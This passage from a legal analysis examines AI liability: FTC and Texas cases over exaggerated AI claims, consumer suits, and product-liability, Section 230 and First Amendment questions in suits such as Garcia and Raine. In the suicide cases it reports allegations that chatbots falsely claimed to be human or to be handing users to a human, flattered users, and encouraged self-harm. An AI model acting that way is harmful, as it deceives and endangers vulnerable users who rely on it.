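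The senators had published no text by mid-September, and the value of the trade depends on its wording. A duty that covers only catastrophes would not help someone who was misled by a chatbot about her health. If the override reached state chatbot laws, she might lose protection and get nothing in return. The trade's value also depends on whether injured people could sue for a breach of the federal duty, and whether they could still bring ordinary tort claims.

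The politics had changed by December, after Democrats won the midterm elections. They take control of Congress in January 2027. Hashim and colleagues count three serious bills on frontier AI: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a version of the FRONTIER Act that Trahan revised in November. None would preempt stronger state laws, a change they call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill, although Trahan says the two are still talking.

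Trahan now wants what she calls "floor preemption", in which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. Startups would get much less uniformity than under a single national rule, because states could keep adding requirements. Someone would also have to decide which state laws are more protective. If a state required fewer audits than Congress did but let injured people sue, a developer and an injured user would probably disagree about whether its law qualified.

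## Enforcement against AI that does not work as advertised

While Congress debates new AI laws, the FTC has been using an existing law against "AI-washing", which means exaggerating what a product's AI can do or advertising AI that isn't there. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts 13 AI-washing cases that the agency filed between 2024 and May 2026. These cases are a good test of Raji and colleagues' claim that regulators already have authority over AI products that don't work.

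### A robot lawyer, a weapons scanner and an AI detector

DoNotPay sold a subscription chatbot it called "the world's first robot lawyer". It advertised "ironclad" demand letters and contracts. It also claimed that the chatbot could check a small business's website for breaches of state and federal law, given only an email address. According to the FTC, the company never tested whether the chatbot's documents and advice were as good as a human lawyer's, and hired no lawyers to check them. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It may no longer advertise that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence.

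The FTC's main charge was that DoNotPay had no evidence for its claim, so the agency did not have to find a bad contract. Under long-standing FTC policy, a company needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before advertising it. This rule suits AI products because an outsider may be unable to measure how well a product works but can ask to see the company's tests.

Two advocacy groups asked for a stricter order. The Center for AI and Digital Policy wanted audits before and after deployment, and EPIC wanted clear disclaimers about possible errors. The FTC rejected both requests in letters collected in *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc* (2025), replying that the company would already need "competent and reliable evidence" for its claims. The order therefore requires DoNotPay to test only what it claims about its product.

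Evolv sells AI scanners that look for weapons at the entrances of stadiums, hospitals and more than 800 schools. The FTC alleged that Evolv advertised the scanners as able to detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. In October 2022 a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife, which someone then used to stab a student. School officials made the system more sensitive, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%. Any detector involves a trade-off between missed weapons and false alarms, so a claim about how many weapons it catches means little without its false alarm rate.

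The settlement required Evolv to let certain schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023, and barred it from misrepresenting the scanners' accuracy. Cera and Koppelman report in *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action* that the company paid no fine and admitted no guilt. They found schools keeping the scanners, and one customer hoped to buy more. A school may reasonably prefer a flawed scanner to none, but its students are at risk, and the settlement gave nothing to the student who was stabbed.

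Workado claimed that its detector could tell AI-written text from human writing with over 98% accuracy. But the underlying model was trained to classify only academic writing, and customers were submitting marketing copy. In tests, it correctly classified about 53% of non-academic AI-generated text, barely better than chance, according to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025). The detector may have worked well on essays, but Workado sold it for use on other kinds of writing.

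The order lasts 20 years. Workado must have evidence for any claim about how well its detectors work, and must describe that evidence on its website within a day of making the claim. It also had to email its customers about the settlement, but it didn't have to pay them anything.

### Rytr and tools that other people misuse

Rytr sold an AI writing service that could produce customer reviews, among other things. The FTC objected that users could post the reviews as if real customers had written them. Its evidence was that some users had generated hundreds or even thousands of reviews. It did not allege that the service worked badly or that Rytr had lied about it. In December 2024, over the dissents of two commissioners, the agency banned Rytr from selling any service for writing reviews but did not require it to pay anything.

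One of the dissenters, Andrew Ferguson, became chairman the next month. President Trump's AI Action Plan then told the agency to reconsider orders that "unduly burden AI innovation", and in December 2025 it cancelled this one. FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* explains that a company can break the law by giving someone else the means to deceive. Courts and the agency have recognised at least three situations in which a company does this:

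- It supplies deceptive marketing material that a seller then uses on consumers.
- Its product is inherently deceptive, which can't be true of a product with a legitimate use.
- It knows, or has reason to know, that its customer will use the product to break the law.

Rytr had not written any deceptive advertisements, and an honest customer could use its service to draft a real review. The original complaint did not allege that Rytr knew of any fraud or that anyone had published the reviews. The agency also rejected the unfairness claim because the complaint showed no likely injury and gave no weight to the tool's benefits. Ferguson had argued in his dissent that the same theory would make the makers of pencils and typewriters liable.

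The timing was political, but the complaint was weak because it didn't identify a single fake review that somebody had posted. Still, pencils are a poor comparison, because a pencil maker never sees what its customers write, while a company that runs an AI model on its own servers can usually read their requests. If its monitoring showed one restaurant owner ordering 5,000 glowing reviews of his own restaurant, the company would struggle to deny that it had reason to know the reviews were fake. This gives companies an incentive to monitor users less, since they may then know less about their users' crimes. The "reason to know" standard limits that incentive but doesn't remove it.

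The decision offers little help to a seller whose product fails honest users, because nobody had complained that Rytr's service was unreliable. DLA Piper notes that the agency used the legal theory behind the Rytr case again in May 2026, against two marketing firms that had supplied a larger company with misleading sales material.

### From advertising claims to frontier models

CMG Media, the larger company in that case, sold an "Active Listening" service that supposedly used AI to pick up conversations through people's smart devices and target advertisements at them. The FTC alleged that the service did not listen to any conversations, and that the companies were reselling email lists from data brokers at a large markup. The three companies agreed to pay a total of $930,000 under orders that the FTC (2026) finalized in August. The customers were small businesses, as they often are in these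 cases. By DLA Piper's count, seven of the last eight cases concerned claims made to other businesses.

In *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, the lawyer Anthony DiResta (2026) writes that the FTC has deliberately curtailed "enforcement related to the actual capabilities of AI products" but still pursues companies that make false statements about those capabilities. Capabilities and statements about them are hard to separate in a case like Workado's, where the advertising was false because the detector was bad. The distinction matters more when a company makes no specific promise.

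Companion chatbots can be as friendly as advertised and still do harm. In September 2025 the FTC demanded information from Alphabet, Meta, Instagram, Snap, OpenAI, xAI and Character Technologies about children's and teenagers' use of such chatbots and the steps the companies had taken to protect them (Ortutay, 2025, *FTC launches inquiry into the great teenage chatbot companion problem*). Holyoak, a commissioner who had pushed for the study, mentioned reports that employees might have warned their companies that they were not doing enough to protect young users. The FTC was using its power to study an industry, which allows it to demand answers without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

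The FTC turned to the largest developers a year later. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) reported the investigation on 30 September. The investigation concerns possible unfair or deceptive acts, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), a blog post that relays accounts from CBS and ABC. By mid-October the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over their recent safety incidents. It requested marketing materials and internal documents in subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, according to International Business Times' *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

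Those requests would let the FTC compare what the companies told the public about safety with what their staff knew. That would be an ordinary deception case on an unusually large scale. An unfairness case over the break-ins themselves would be more novel, since the agency would have to show substantial injury to consumers, and Hugging Face was not OpenAI's customer. (Florida and California have already sued OpenAI under their own laws.)

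### A hallucination rate below 0.001%

States have brought similar cases, and one shows how hard it can be to check an accuracy claim. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells AI that summarises patients' condition and treatment for hospital staff. At least four major Texas hospitals used it, according to the Texas Attorney General's office. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. The attorney general, Ken Paxton, investigated and in September 2024 called the company's figures "likely inaccurate".

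Pieces had recently announced that it had produced more than 5.4 million summaries (Fierce Healthcare, *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*). If the rate applied to whole summaries, no more than about 54 should have contained a severe hallucination, such as an invented diagnosis that could lead a doctor to give the wrong drug.

The obvious test is to have clinicians compare a random sample of summaries with the patients' records. If *p* is the true rate of severe errors, the chance of finding none in *n* summaries is

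(1 − *p*)^*n*

If the true rate of severe errors were 1 in 10,000, ten times what Pieces advertised, clinicians who checked 10,000 summaries would still have a 37% chance of finding none. To be 95% confident that the rate is below *p*, they would need to check about 3/*p* summaries and find no severe errors.

| Summaries checked, with no severe error found | Highest rate still plausible (95% confidence) | Severe errors that rate would mean in 5.4 million summaries |
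|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 16,200 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 1,620 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 54 |

Checking 300,000 summaries at ten minutes each would take 25 clinicians working full-time for a year. A single severe error in the sample would raise the number needed to about 475,000. A company could have software screen the summaries first, but if the software caught only half of the severe errors, the product would look twice as safe as it was.

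How the error rate is defined matters just as much. Suppose a typical summary contains 20 factual statements and the company counts errors per statement. A rate of 1 in 100,000 statements would mean a severe error in about one summary in 5,000, or 1,080 in 5.4 million. Someone also has to decide which errors are severe and whether omitting a patient's penicillin allergy counts as a hallucination.

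It is much easier to disprove a badly exaggerated accuracy claim than to prove a true one. If Pieces' figure was right, investigators who checked 1,000 summaries would have had only about a 1% chance of finding even one severe error. But Paxton's announcement gave no error rate of its own, so the public still doesn't know how accurate the product was.

The parties filed the settlement in a Texas court as an "assurance of voluntary compliance". If Pieces advertises such a figure, it must clearly disclose what the figure means or have an outside auditor substantiate it, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. It must also tell customers about known ways of misusing its products that could harm people. In return, the state released its claims about the advertised figures. The state's consumer protection law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy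 World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024), but Pieces said in a press release that the settlement was not financial, according to Healthcare Dive.

The agreement lasts five years, and the state can end it after one. Pieces denied any wrongdoing and told the HIPAA Journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. It also accused Paxton's office of misrepresenting the agreement in a press release.

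Disclosure could be useful to a hospital, which may employ a statistician who knows that 1,000 summaries without an error can't support a claimed error rate of 1 in 100,000. The hospital also has the patients' records and could run its own test. But the requirement lets Pieces choose disclosure instead of an audit, so the company could comply without any outsider checking its figure. The requirement also sets no maximum error rate. Patients will probably never see the company's marketing, so they depend on the hospital to read it carefully.

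### Customers who lose only money

Government cases rarely get much money for individual customers, who may have to sue for themselves. In 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement discounts. The chatbot wrongly told him he could book at full price and claim the discount afterwards, and the airline refused to refund the difference. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* recounts the airline's argument that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own words.

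A Canadian small-claims tribunal rejected that argument in 2024 and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, plus interest and fees. The correct policy was elsewhere on Air Canada's website, but the tribunal saw no reason a customer should have to check one part of the site against another. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the facts were unusually simple because the chatbot was describing the airline's own policy and Moffatt could work out his loss from the price of a ticket.

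*Craddock v. OpenAI*, an American lawsuit from July 2026, is a much harder case. The owner of a bridal design business in California bought a premium ChatGPT subscription, used it to draft confidentiality agreements and sent them to manufacturers. She says the agreements were incomplete and left her designs poorly protected. Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* (2026) describes a session from midnight until 5 a.m. in which she questioned the chatbot's truthfulness and asked it to sign contracts promising to tell the truth. The chatbot produced what it called a binding electronic signature. Her claims include misrepresentation, breach of consumer protection law and breach of the contract to tell the truth.

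The contract claim is probably the weakest. If other courts follow *Moffatt*, a company is responsible for what its chatbot tells customers, but that doesn't mean the chatbot can commit the company to new contracts. The designer would have to show that she reasonably believed OpenAI had authorised ChatGPT to sign contracts on its behalf.

Her other claims have to avoid the economic loss rule. Under this rule, American courts generally refuse to award damages in negligence or product liability to someone who has lost only money, with no injury to a person or to other property. In 1986 the US Supreme Court applied it to ship turbines that had damaged only themselves. The Court reasoned that buyers and sellers can divide that kind of risk by contract, for instance by agreeing on a higher price for a better warranty. Courts also worry that financial losses can spread without limit. In 2019 California's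 highest court rejected claims from businesses that had lost customers when a gas leak drove residents out of a Los Angeles neighbourhood.

This rule would be an obstacle for the bridal designer and for most people who lose money through bad AI advice on law, tax or investments. It would not be one for the woman whose symptom checker missed her heart attack, because she suffered a physical injury. Software that deletes a company's database is a borderline case, because courts disagree about whether data counts as property.

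The rule has exceptions. It generally doesn't protect a seller that lied, some courts allow claims for careless misstatements, and consumer protection statutes often let buyers recover purely financial losses. The designer's choice of claims makes sense given these exceptions. The argument about bargaining is also weak for consumer AI, since consumers don't negotiate the terms of a $20 subscription.

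OpenAI may reply that it warned her. Robin Feldman, a law professor, told the Daily Journal that chatbots often carry a notice that AI makes mistakes, and that a court will have to ask whether such warnings were enough. A warning can undermine a claim for misrepresentation, because the customer must have reasonably relied on the company's statement. The warning may matter less under a consumer protection statute if the advertising promised a capable business assistant and the warning was in small print. Contracts also often limit damages. If the terms capped them at a year's fees, a customer who paid $20 a month could recover no more than $240, even if she lost far more by following bad advice.

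Many customers never get their case before a judge because the terms of service require them to use a private arbitrator instead. These arbitration clauses usually prohibit class actions too. The Supreme Court upheld such a clause in 2011 in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion*, a dispute over $30.22 in sales tax on a phone advertised as free. If an AI tax assistant cost 10,000 people $100 each, they would lose $1 million in total, but almost none of them would pursue a $100 claim alone.

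Arbitration also weakens Dickinson's case for letting judges develop the law gradually, since arbitrators mostly work in private and their decisions set no precedent. But arbitration clauses bind only people who agreed to them, so the FTC and state attorneys general can still sue. This makes public enforcement especially important for small losses.

### What deception law leaves out

Rules against deception have less force when a seller promises little. Workado could lawfully keep selling its detector for use on blog posts if it stated prominently that it identified only 53% of AI-generated posts, though few people would buy it. The symptom checker is more worrying. If the company dropped its line about nurses and advertised only "helpful information about your symptoms", the FTC would have much less to object to, even if the app kept missing heart attacks. Every sale implies that the product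 is fit for use, and that implied claim would help against a product that never works, but much less against an app that is right nine times out of ten.

The FTC's proposed statement on AI accuracy would do little about ordinary mistakes, since it is aimed at deliberate steering. But DiResta notes that a company could still deceive customers by misrepresenting how often its model gets things wrong, as Texas accused Pieces of doing.

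The ban on unfair practices applies even when a company has made no promises, and the FTC has used it against AI that worked badly. In December 2023 it accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition that wrongly identified thousands of customers as suspected shoplifters. Staff followed some of them around the shop, searched them or called the police. These people had not bought the software or seen it advertised. The agency banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security for five years.

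Cases like this are less common, partly because the agency has to prove injury, whereas in a case like DoNotPay's it only has to compare an advertisement with the evidence behind it. The agency's reasons for cancelling the Rytr order suggest it will now want more proof of injury before calling an AI product unfair.

The FTC also has difficulty recovering money for consumers. For decades it obtained refunds by asking a federal court for an injunction and repayment in the same case. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that the agency's power to seek injunctions did not include a power to seek money, overturning a $1.27 billion award against a payday lending business. That left only a slower route, an administrative case followed by a court case, which the FTC would have had to take against CMG if the company hadn't settled. A company that knows this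 can hold out for a cheaper settlement.

The FTC can get refunds faster if a company breaks a formal rule, such as those on telemarketing and business opportunities. This helps explain some much larger judgments. Air AI sold entrepreneurs a business opportunity based on conversational AI, and the FTC accused it of making deceptive promises about earnings and refunds. The settlement included an $18 million judgment, but the company and its owners will pay only $50,000 because they couldn't pay the full amount, according to CFO Dive. No comparable rule covers general claims about an AI product's accuracy.

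The agency can usually fine only repeat offenders. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 after the agency accused it of violating a 2012 privacy order. Workado paid nothing, but another unsupported accuracy claim in the next two decades could cost it more than $50,000 per violation. A competitor making the same claim for the first time would not face that fine.

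## Whether an AI system counts as a product

A company that makes few promises about its chatbot faces little risk under laws against deception. Someone the chatbot injures can sue under product liability or negligence law, but strict product liability applies only to products. If a judge decides that the chatbot is a service, or that the complaint is really about ideas, the strict liability claims fail before anyone examines how the company built the chatbot.

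The injured person could still claim negligence, and Sharkey points out that courts already judge product designs in much the same way. But whether the claim is for negligence or product liability can decide a close case. In California, once she has shown that a product's design caused her injury, the manufacturer may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. In a negligence case, she has to prove that the company was careless, and courts have often found that a company owed no duty of care when the harm was a suicide.

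### Books, charts and apps

The Restatement, an influential summary of American law, defines a product as a tangible thing distributed commercially for use or consumption. Electricity and buildings can qualify if they are sold and used in a way similar enough to tangible goods. Courts have typically viewed software as a service, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Courts have also refused to treat ideas as products, even when a company prints and sells them.

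In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people picked and ate wild mushrooms after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, and both needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court ruled that the publisher was not strictly liable, because the book's paper and binding were a product but the information in it was not. The judges feared that strict liability would discourage authors from sharing ideas. Courts had held makers of aeronautical charts strictly liable for errors, but the judges reasoned that a chart is a technical tool, like a compass, while the mushroom book was more like a book on how to use a compass. They added that software might also be a product if it failed to produce the result it was designed for.

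The symptom checker could fall on either side of that line. The woman read its answer as she might read a medical encyclopedia, but she used the app as an instrument, entering her symptoms and acting on the result. Unlike an encyclopedia, the app tailored its answer to her. ChatGPT is harder to classify because people ask it for things as different as poems and drug doses.

Supporters of product status argue that the usual reasons for strict liability apply to AI as well as to cars. The maker controls the design, customers can't inspect it, and the company can spread the cost of injuries across millions of sales. Opponents reply that a chatbot, like a professional adviser, writes a new answer for each user, and that a doctor is liable for bad advice only if she was careless. But a doctor's mistake usually hurts one patient, whereas a flawed model can repeat its mistake for everyone who describes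 the same symptoms.

Some judges separate an app's design from its content. In 2022 a Florida court let a person struck by a Lyft driver bring product liability claims over the company's app, which had allegedly distracted the driver. The claims concerned the app's design rather than the ideas in it. Judges disagree about whether social media platforms are products. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) contrasts two California rulings from 2023. One judge said Facebook was more like a service, while another refused to classify whole platforms and asked whether each disputed feature resembled a product.

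The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, counts software, including AI, as a product. But its preamble excludes information, such as the content of an e-book, so European courts may still have to decide whether a chatbot's bad advice counts as a software defect or as wrong information.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

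Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he downloaded Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters, in April 2023. He killed himself the following February. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google. Judge Anne Conway recounts Garcia's allegations in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025). She had to treat them as true because the defendants asked her to dismiss the case before anyone had produced evidence.

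Sewell mostly talked to characters based on *Game of Thrones*. Some of the conversations were romantic or sexual, and he wrote in a journal that he couldn't go a day without one of the characters. He withdrew from his family and quit his basketball team. His therapist, who didn't know about the app, blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and asked the character what it would think if he could "come home right now". It urged him to, and he killed himself moments later.

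Conway dismissed one claim and let the rest go ahead. The main ones were:

| Claim | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Strict product liability | Went ahead | The app was a product so far as the claims concerned its design |
| Failure to warn | Went ahead | Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the danger |
| Negligence | Went ahead | Releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control |
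| Deceptive and unfair practices | Went ahead | Characters allegedly insisted that they were real people, and Sewell believed it |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Dismissed | The alleged conduct involved no physical contact and was not directed at Garcia |

The deception claim was based on misleading statements from the chatbot itself, so it did not require a false advertisement. This could help when a company's marketing promises very little.

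On strict liability, Conway separated Garcia's objections to the app's content, which concerned what the characters wrote about sex and suicide, from her objections to its design. Garcia objected that the app didn't confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent material, and made its characters imitate human habits such as stuttering. Conway allowed these design claims to proceed even though Sewell had been harmed by conversations, because she reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects".

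An age check is plainly a design feature, because a company can add one without changing what the characters write to adults. The human mannerisms are harder to classify, because a novelist also makes characters stutter, and readers would call that expression. Conway's causal argument could also be too broad. Almost any harmful sentence from a chatbot is possible only because of how the company designed it, so a court that relied on that argument alone would classify little as content.

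Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app. Conway let Garcia pursue Google as the maker of a component, because Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to the underlying model and supplied computing services that the app could not run without. It would not have been enough that the app used similar technology Google had made public. The same reasoning could apply to the firm that licensed its model for the symptom checker, because that firm did much more than publish research.

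In July 2025 Conway refused to let the defendants appeal early. In January 2026 Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case, JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports.

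So no jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused Sewell's death, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning. Her ruling doesn't bind other judges, and lawyers describe it differently. National Law Review's article says she determined that the chatbot was a product for the purposes of Garcia's claims, whereas Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the question remained open. The first description is closer to what she wrote, but she was ruling on untested allegations.

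The ruling has probably had more influence on lawyers than on judges so far. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman predicted that the ruling would encourage more suits, and warned that early victories like this one might offer "false hope".

### *Raine* and the other ChatGPT cases

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, after he killed himself at 16. They brought claims for defective design and failure to warn, under both strict liability and negligence. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they alleged that OpenAI used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. That allegation suits a product claim well because it concerns a safeguard the company had already built, rather than an idea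 ChatGPT expressed.

The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) combined *Raine* with 11 other cases for pretrial purposes in February 2026. Of the eight that were in the original request, two concerned minors and four accused OpenAI of violating California's criminal law against encouraging suicide, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. By 1 December there were 33 coordinated suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One judge now handles the preliminary questions for all of them, so a single ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product could affect dozens of families.

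Many of the complaints concern GPT-4o. OpenAI withdrew the most flattering version of this model in April 2025. The parents of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old who killed himself, say the model encouraged him to withdraw from other people and falsely told him it was handing him over to a human. According to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), they list safer alternatives, such as ending conversations about self-harm and connecting users to real crisis help.

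Kristie Carrier's lawyers make an unusually detailed argument about changes in ChatGPT's design. Her daughter Alice, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal, killed herself in July 2025. According to Tech Justice Law's *Complaint*, when Alice mentioned suicide in March 2024, ChatGPT told her to contact a crisis line and people she trusted. The lawyers allege that later updates to GPT-4o made it more emotional, more agreeable and better at remembering her, and that by 2025 it agreed with her reasons for not calling a crisis line. If the evidence supports this, an earlier version of the product gave the same user safer answers. That looks more like a design problem than an objection to a particular idea, although her messages had also changed over those months.

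OpenAI denies liability. In its November 2025 answer to the Raines' lawsuit, it argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. In the coordinated cases, it calls ChatGPT a "software-based service", according to National Law Review. Neither that label nor the court's official name for the proceedings, "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", is strong evidence of whether ChatGPT is a product. A judge will have to look at what each family says went wrong.

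Newer suits over wrong advice may be harder to present as design cases. According to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a Florida pastor says inaccurate medical advice from ChatGPT led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that in October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued over a schedule ChatGPT allegedly wrote for reducing her anti-seizure medication. OpenAI could compare both cases to the mushroom book. The parents' best reply is probably that a safe design would have refused to write the schedule or insisted on a doctor's approval.

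The distinction between design and content helps people manipulated by a chatbot, because they can point to design features such as memory and a humanlike manner. It helps less when a chatbot gives a wrong answer, which is a more common kind of failure.

As of early December 2026, the San Francisco court does not appear to have ruled on the product question or set a trial date. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reports that the litigation could take years and that lawyers for the families told the judge in July there could be 50 or more suits.

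In a related federal suit, the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, blames ChatGPT for his suicide. OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to halt the suit because of a state case about the mother's death. Seeborg refused in April 2026, finding "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve everything, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product.

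### Section 230 and text that a model writes

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects websites from liability for what other people post. If a user posts dangerous medical advice on a forum, a reader who follows it can generally sue the user but not the forum. The protection covers only information from "another information content provider", and anyone even partly responsible for creating information counts as its provider.

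When ChatGPT writes a medication schedule, no one else has written it, so OpenAI looks at least partly responsible for creating it. OpenAI could reply that the model learned from other people's writing and that the user's prompt shaped the answer. That argument is reasonable for an AI search tool that copies a paragraph from a medical website, but much weaker for a schedule that exists nowhere else. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 would not protect text an AI generates, but the Court did not decide the question.

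Character.AI is more complicated because users can create their own characters by supplying a name and description, and the company could argue that those users are the providers. But Garcia alleged that such characters still depend mainly on the company's programming and training data. Judge Conway didn't have to resolve this because the defendants relied on the First Amendment instead.

People who sue social media companies often avoid Section 230 by objecting to a platform's design rather than its users' posts. In February 2026 a California judge tentatively accepted this approach in the state's suit against TikTok over allegedly addictive features, according to Bloomberg Law's *California's TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026). Families suing AI companies use the same argument, but they need it less because the company's own model produced the words they complain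 about.

### The First Amendment

If those words belong to the company, it can argue that the First Amendment protects them as speech. Character Technologies made a version of this argument in *Garcia*, based on its users' right to receive information. It cited many cases in which courts dismissed claims that films, games or other media had caused a suicide or killing, as AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* recounts.

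Garcia replied that free speech law protects the expression of human intentions, and that nobody had intended to say what the chatbot wrote. Her lawyers compared the chatbot to a parrot, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*. They added that listeners have a right to receive speech only if there is a human speaker.

Conway agreed that the company could defend its users' rights, as a beer seller had once been allowed to do for its customers. But she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. The company had compared its characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects, without explaining how they were alike. She also drew on an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked whether a person makes an expressive choice when a company hands its content decisions to an AI.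 Conway allowed the company to raise the defence again with more evidence.

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group, supported an early appeal. Its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) warns that if AI output has no First Amendment protection, the government will have "almost limitless power" over what information AI systems may provide. This concern is serious because a state could then ban chatbots from explaining how to get an abortion, or from criticising its governor, and users would have no free speech claim.

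A court can treat a chatbot's answers as speech and still hold the company liable for some of them, as courts already do with false advertising and bad legal advice. In 2019 the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the conviction of Michelle Carter, who had pressed her boyfriend to kill himself in texts and phone calls, and rejected her First Amendment defence. A chatbot's answers to one suicidal person resemble her messages more than a song, whose writer knows nothing about the person listening. Carter acted deliberately, though, and no AI company has a comparable intention towards a particular user. A rule requiring age checks or a link to a crisis line would be easier to defend, because it would restrict very little of what a chatbot could discuss.

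The next direct test of *Garcia* may come from Florida, where victims of a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University and their families are suing OpenAI in federal court. One widow says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack and that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss three of the suits. It argues that ChatGPT is not a product and that chatbots are not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. OpenAI's position is stronger than Character Technologies' was if ChatGPT only supplied facts that the gunman could have found in a library. The victims' case is stronger if they can show that a safer design would have detected his plan.

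## How a defect and its harm are proved

Even if a judge accepts that the symptom checker is a product, the woman whose heart attack it missed must still prove that its design was defective and that the defect damaged her heart. Her screenshot of the app's advice proves only that the app was wrong once. In a case about Tesla's Autopilot, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida explains that a manufacturer doesn't have to design a product that can never hurt anyone (*Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions*, 2025).

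### Two tests for a defective design

Florida courts use two tests for design defects, and most other states use one of them or a mixture. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in a foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, the injured person must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that the product is not reasonably safe without it.

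Sharkey writes that the Restatement adopted the consumer-expectations test in 1965, when most product cases concerned manufacturing defects such as exploding bottles. As more people sued over designs, courts began to weigh a design's benefits against its risks. The 1998 edition of the Restatement required anyone who challenges a design to identify a reasonable alternative. Most courts haven't adopted that requirement, according to Sharkey, but a plaintiff who can't describe a safer design gives the jury little to compare the product with.

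Consumers often have no clear idea how safe a complicated product should be. In a 1994 case about a Camaro whose floor had crumpled in a crash, California's highest court limited the consumer-expectations test to accidents that people can judge from everyday experience. Most people would be sure that a chatbot shouldn't encourage a teenager to kill himself, but very few could say how often a health app may misjudge an aching jaw.

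Consumer expectations can also fall. If everyone knows that chatbots make things up, a company can argue that ordinary consumers expect false answers, so a reputation for unreliability helps the whole industry defend itself. Advertising can raise expectations again, because a jury may compare an app with a nurse if the company promised it would be "as reliable as a nurse."

### Safer designs for a language model

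In a car case, the alternative design might be a stronger seat or a shielded fuel tank. For a language model, the injured person has several options:

| Alternative design | How she could show that it would work | What the company would probably reply |
|---|---|---|
| Another training run, with different data or rewards | Results from similar models | Retraining changes thousands of other answers, some for the worse |
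| A filter that checks replies before users see them | Run it on the saved conversation | It blocks harmless replies too |
| A rule that the model must refuse certain requests, such as schedules for stopping a medicine | Examples of chatbots that refuse | People who can't reach a doctor lose useful information |
| An age check | Websites that already have one | It inconveniences adults without protecting them |
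| An earlier version of the model | Old conversations, or new tests of the old version | The earlier version was worse at other tasks |

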